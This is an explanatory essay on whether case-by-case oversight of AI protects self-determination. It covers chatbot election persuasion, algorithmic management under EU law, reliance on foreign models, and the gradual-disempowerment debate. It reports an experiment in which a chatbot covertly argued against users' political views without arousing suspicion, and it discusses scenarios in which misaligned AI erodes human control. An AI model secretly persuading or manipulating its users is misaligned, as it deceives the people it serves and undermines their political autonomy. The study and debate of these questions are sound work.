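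A person can also have individual self-determination without collective self-determination. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, notes that someone can see the world accurately and act on their own values while living in circumstances that conflict with those values. A freelance translator, for example, might freely choose every job but have no say in the rules of the platform that offers the work.

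### Can chatbots change how people vote?

A company or campaign whose chatbot talks to millions of people might be able to swing an election. Each voter would still cast a free vote, but the chatbot's owner would have far more influence on the result than anyone else.

Chatbots are persuasive when people agree to a debate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 written conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI persuaded participants to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with about 7 pence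 for professional fundraisers.

The systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced a system to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. However, when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

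A chatbot has much less influence if it has to wait for politics to come up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

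The hidden campaign shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, they shifted support by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. The chatbot had an opportunity to raise its arguments in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the hidden-campaign group never encountered them. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, which suggests that passing remarks are much less persuasive than a debate.

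The two studies are compatible, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what happens once a political conversation starts, while Velez and colleagues also measured how often such conversations start. Together they suggest that a campaign openly debating with willing voters would have more effect per person than a company secretly instructing a general assistant. But the field experiment covered one issue, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training. A company that trained a model specifically to persuade might have a larger effect.

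Small effects can also decide close votes. Suppose a million of a chatbot's users vote in a referendum, and half of them oppose the proposal. If the chatbot persuades 1% of the opponents to support it, 5,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 10,000.

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. It exempts tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. A campaign's debating chatbot would therefore need human oversight once the high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The requirement probably would not cover a general assistant, because its declared purpose is not to influence votes, and a company that secretly instructed it to do so would be unlikely to declare that. Article 5 of the Act bans purposefully manipulative techniques, but only if they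 distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, and it is unclear whether changing someone's vote would count.

An overseer could stop a campaign's chatbot from giving voters a false election date, but checking everything it tells them would be much harder. If each conversation contains 37 claims and each claim takes two minutes to check, 1,000 conversations a day would need about 154 full-time checkers. The overseer also works for the campaign, which wants the chatbot to persuade voters. And if every claim is true, the overseer has nothing to correct, even though the chatbot may give one side far more influence than the other.

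Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that put the same questions to a chatbot over time and check whether its answers become more political. Such audits could detect hidden persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. They would not address developers' power to decide openly which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this power a possible source of influence even if everyone has equal access to the models.

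### When officials cannot explain or change a system

Voters in a democracy control public authorities by electing people who can change what those authorities do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a way to keep a government's goals in line with the people's, because a government that pursues other goals can lose power. Voting works this way only if a new government can change the systems it inherits.

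Suppose the city councillors who bought the ranking tool in the hiring example lose an election to candidates who promised to stop penalising career breaks. The new councillors ask the provider to change the tool, but the provider refuses to retrain a standard product for one customer, and the contract runs for another four years. Recruiters can override individual rankings, but the tool will keep applying a policy that residents voted against.

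Courts also find it harder to control public power when officials cannot explain the systems they use. Muller points out that when judges and lawyers cannot understand how a system reached its result, a judgment that relies on it is harder to justify and to appeal. The Dutch government's SyRI system, for example, combined data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, and officials then decided whether to investigate. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check how the system worked. Having human investigators examine the people SyRI flagged did not solve this problem, because the investigators could not show the public why it had flagged them.

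However, a system can escape democratic control even when it is easy to understand. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple average that anyone could understand, and ministers could have stopped it at any time but chose not to for years. Software can even make government more responsive, because one update can apply a new law in every office on the same day, while thousands of officials might take months to change their habits.

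An official who oversees such a system can correct individual decisions, record why they were wrong and refuse to act on a result that nobody can justify. To change the policy inside the software, the authority needs powers such as access to the decision rules, the right to demand changes and a way to end the contract early. It has to secure these powers before it signs the contract, which the overseer rarely negotiates.

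### Management by algorithm

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire and dismiss them, assign their tasks and set their pay. Many earn less than the minimum wage, and they can lose their income overnight if they lose access to the app.

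Workers can also lose their livelihood without any identifiable decision. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on online marketplaces who remain available for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings influence who gets work, so a freelancer who falls in the rankings may never receive a refusal that they could contest.

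The Platform Work Directive, (EU) 2024/2831, goes further than the AI Act in several ways. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any equally harmful decision. Platforms must have enough competent staff to oversee their systems, with authority to override those systems, and must not dismiss or discipline those staff for doing their job. The AI Act gives the recruiter in the hiring example no such explicit protection.

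Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, such as changing the system or no longer using it. The evaluation could detect a ranking that gradually deprives older freelancers of work, which a review of suspended accounts would miss.

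Workers can demand an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported. They can also ask for a review of important decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Drivers for Uber and Ola had to go to court under the GDPR to get some of this information.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Most platform workers therefore cannot yet rely on national laws that implement these rights.

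The directive does not cover employees managed by algorithm at conventional employers, such as warehouse workers whose targets adjust automatically. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose wider rules on algorithmic management, including human decisions on matters such as hiring and dismissal. The Commission planned to address the subject in a Quality Jobs Act, and Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the Act should guarantee independent human review and make employers responsible for software they buy. They cite a survey in which 42% of EU employers used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose.

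Workers who have no influence over the rules can have little self-determination under either an algorithm or a human manager, so the algorithm itself may not be the problem. Human managers also set harsh targets and favour their friends. Some workers like choosing their hours in an app, and a well-designed system might distribute shifts more fairly than a foreman.

A pay cut illustrates the limits of case-by-case oversight. Suppose a courier makes 20 deliveries a day at €4 each, and the platform cuts the rate by 5%. The courier loses €4 a day, or €880 over 220 working days. An overseer who checks every payment will find each one correct at the new rate. To restore the old rate, couriers need the power to negotiate it.

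Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining to cover the introduction and design of these systems, because telling workers about a system shortly before installation gives them no real influence. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to show that this would work everywhere, but the result counts against the assumption that workers' influence must make a system less efficient.

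### Depending on a few foreign models

A country with excellent oversight laws may still be unable to inspect, alter or replace the models its government and companies use. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites an estimate that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid online interfaces. It warns that a fault in one of these services could affect many organisations at once. The 88% figure excludes models that organisations run on their own computers, so it overstates their overall dependence on the three companies.

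A second supplier protects against ordinary breakdowns. If a service fails on 1% of days, an authority that relies on it will be without it three or four days a year. If the authority can switch to another service that fails equally often and independently, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. But a political dispute could affect both at once if their suppliers have to obey the same foreign government.

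This risk became more concrete in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had suspended its services to the court, but the episode still made European governments ask what they would do if an American company had to cut them off.

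The EU pursues technological sovereignty, the ability to develop, control or replace important technology, through investment, public purchasing and rules on switching cloud providers. In April 2025 the Commission presented plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models, with €20 billion in investment. In its Apply AI strategy of October 2025, it encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. It also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand computing capacity. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, already gives customers the right to switch cloud providers and will ban switching charges from January 2027.

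One argument against sovereignty measures is that they can make services worse. If a hospital has to use a European model that is weaker than the alternatives, its patients may get worse diagnoses. Preferences for local suppliers can also raise prices and provoke trade retaliation. A European company may be just as secretive as an American one, and a government that supports a single national champion becomes dependent on that company instead. Public bodies could get much of the same protection for less money by keeping a second supplier, or by running a model whose files they can copy, inspect and modify, wherever its developer is based.

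These objections are strongest against buying European systems only because they are European. They are weaker for services that must run without interruption, such as pension payments, where a less capable system may be worth accepting if nobody abroad can switch it off.

Overseers can notice when a foreign provider's update changes a system's behaviour, and they can stop using the system if they have an alternative. If a ministry has dismissed the staff who used to process claims by hand, turning the system off also stops the payments. Sterz and colleagues' term "pseudo-option" would fit this kind of off switch, since nobody could reasonably leave the system off for long.

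### Losing influence while every system is supervised

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) takes these worries much further, arguing that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society without any AI system suddenly seizing power. In Jedlička's summary of this process (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI replaces people as workers and economic decision-makers, produces more and more of their culture, and runs a state that is effective but no longer democratic.

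The argument is that institutions serve people partly because voters and consumers have some deliberate control over them, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and officials, so those in charge have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI can do nearly all the work, that reason largely disappears.

Each step may still look sensible. A company that lets AI run its purchasing can undercut one that does not, so its competitors follow. A ministry uses AI to draft laws because the drafts are better. As people earn less from work, they lose economic power they could have used in politics, and a culture produced by AI may make further steps seem normal. An overseer can confirm that the purchasing system buys the right parts and that the drafts contain no errors, but nobody is responsible for checking whether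 people still have a say in the direction of society.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions and remain in charge, as long as they can change the objectives and rules and take the authority back. They become permanently disempowered only if they lose this influence and any realistic means of restoring it. They could still hold formal authority after that. For example, a parliament could still vote on laws but no longer be able to reject them.

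Tom Davidson's most important objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that somebody would still own the AI. If people earn no wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among some humans unless the systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. He also thinks that a gradual process would give people time to notice and respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could improve those decisions.

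Suppose 100 households share an income of 100 units. Wages account for 60 units, divided equally, and ten households own all the capital, which earns the other 40. An ordinary household receives 0.6 units and an owner 4.6. If AI then takes over all the work and total income doubles, each owner receives 20 units and the other 90 households receive nothing unless the owners share or the state taxes them. Humans as a group are richer, but nine in ten households depend on decisions they may have little power to influence. Davidson's objection is a good reply to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it gives little reason to think the majority would keep their self-determination.

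Kulveit responds in *Also very rough response* that property rights and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so more would depend on the state continuing to serve people. Formal ownership may also give little control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another participant objects that British kings did not lose power so peacefully. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them.

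Jedlička also criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out open conflict. They assume that each change encourages the next, and ignore the strikes, protests and new laws that might reverse it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Both replies are reasonable, but they assume that political action will remain effective, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A strike, for instance, puts no pressure on an employer who no longer needs workers.

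The debate about gradual disempowerment consists of arguments about a future economy, and historical comparisons can support either side. None of this is evidence that gradual disempowerment will happen, but it does show that supervising every individual system well would not be enough to rule it out.

### Changing the rules

Elections can change what a public system is for if the law and the authority's contracts let a new government alter or abandon it. Green proposes requiring democratic approval before an agency adopts an algorithm. This would help because voters have more options while the old staff and procedures are still in place.

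Competition policy can give people other companies to choose from. In the field experiment on persuasion, people whose chatbot secretly argued with them were slightly less willing to keep using it. That reluctance restrains a company only if its users have a good alternative. But competition also drives the handovers that Kulveit and colleagues fear, since a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that does not. Preventing these handovers would require rules that bind all competitors.

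Labour rights let workers negotiate targets and pay formulas, whereas an overseer can only apply them correctly. These rights are most powerful while employers still need workers, which is a reason to establish them early.

Public ownership could give a community control over essential models and give its members, including households with no capital, a share of the income. It would also give the government a powerful means of persuasion, so a public model would need to be as independent of ministers as good public broadcasters are.

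Case-level oversight can supply these institutions with evidence. Suppose reviewers at a delivery platform reopen 300 accounts in a year and record that the platform had closed 200 of them because its app wrongly counted time in traffic jams as idling. If the couriers' representatives see those records, they can demand that the platform change the rule instead of waiting for it to correct each mistake.
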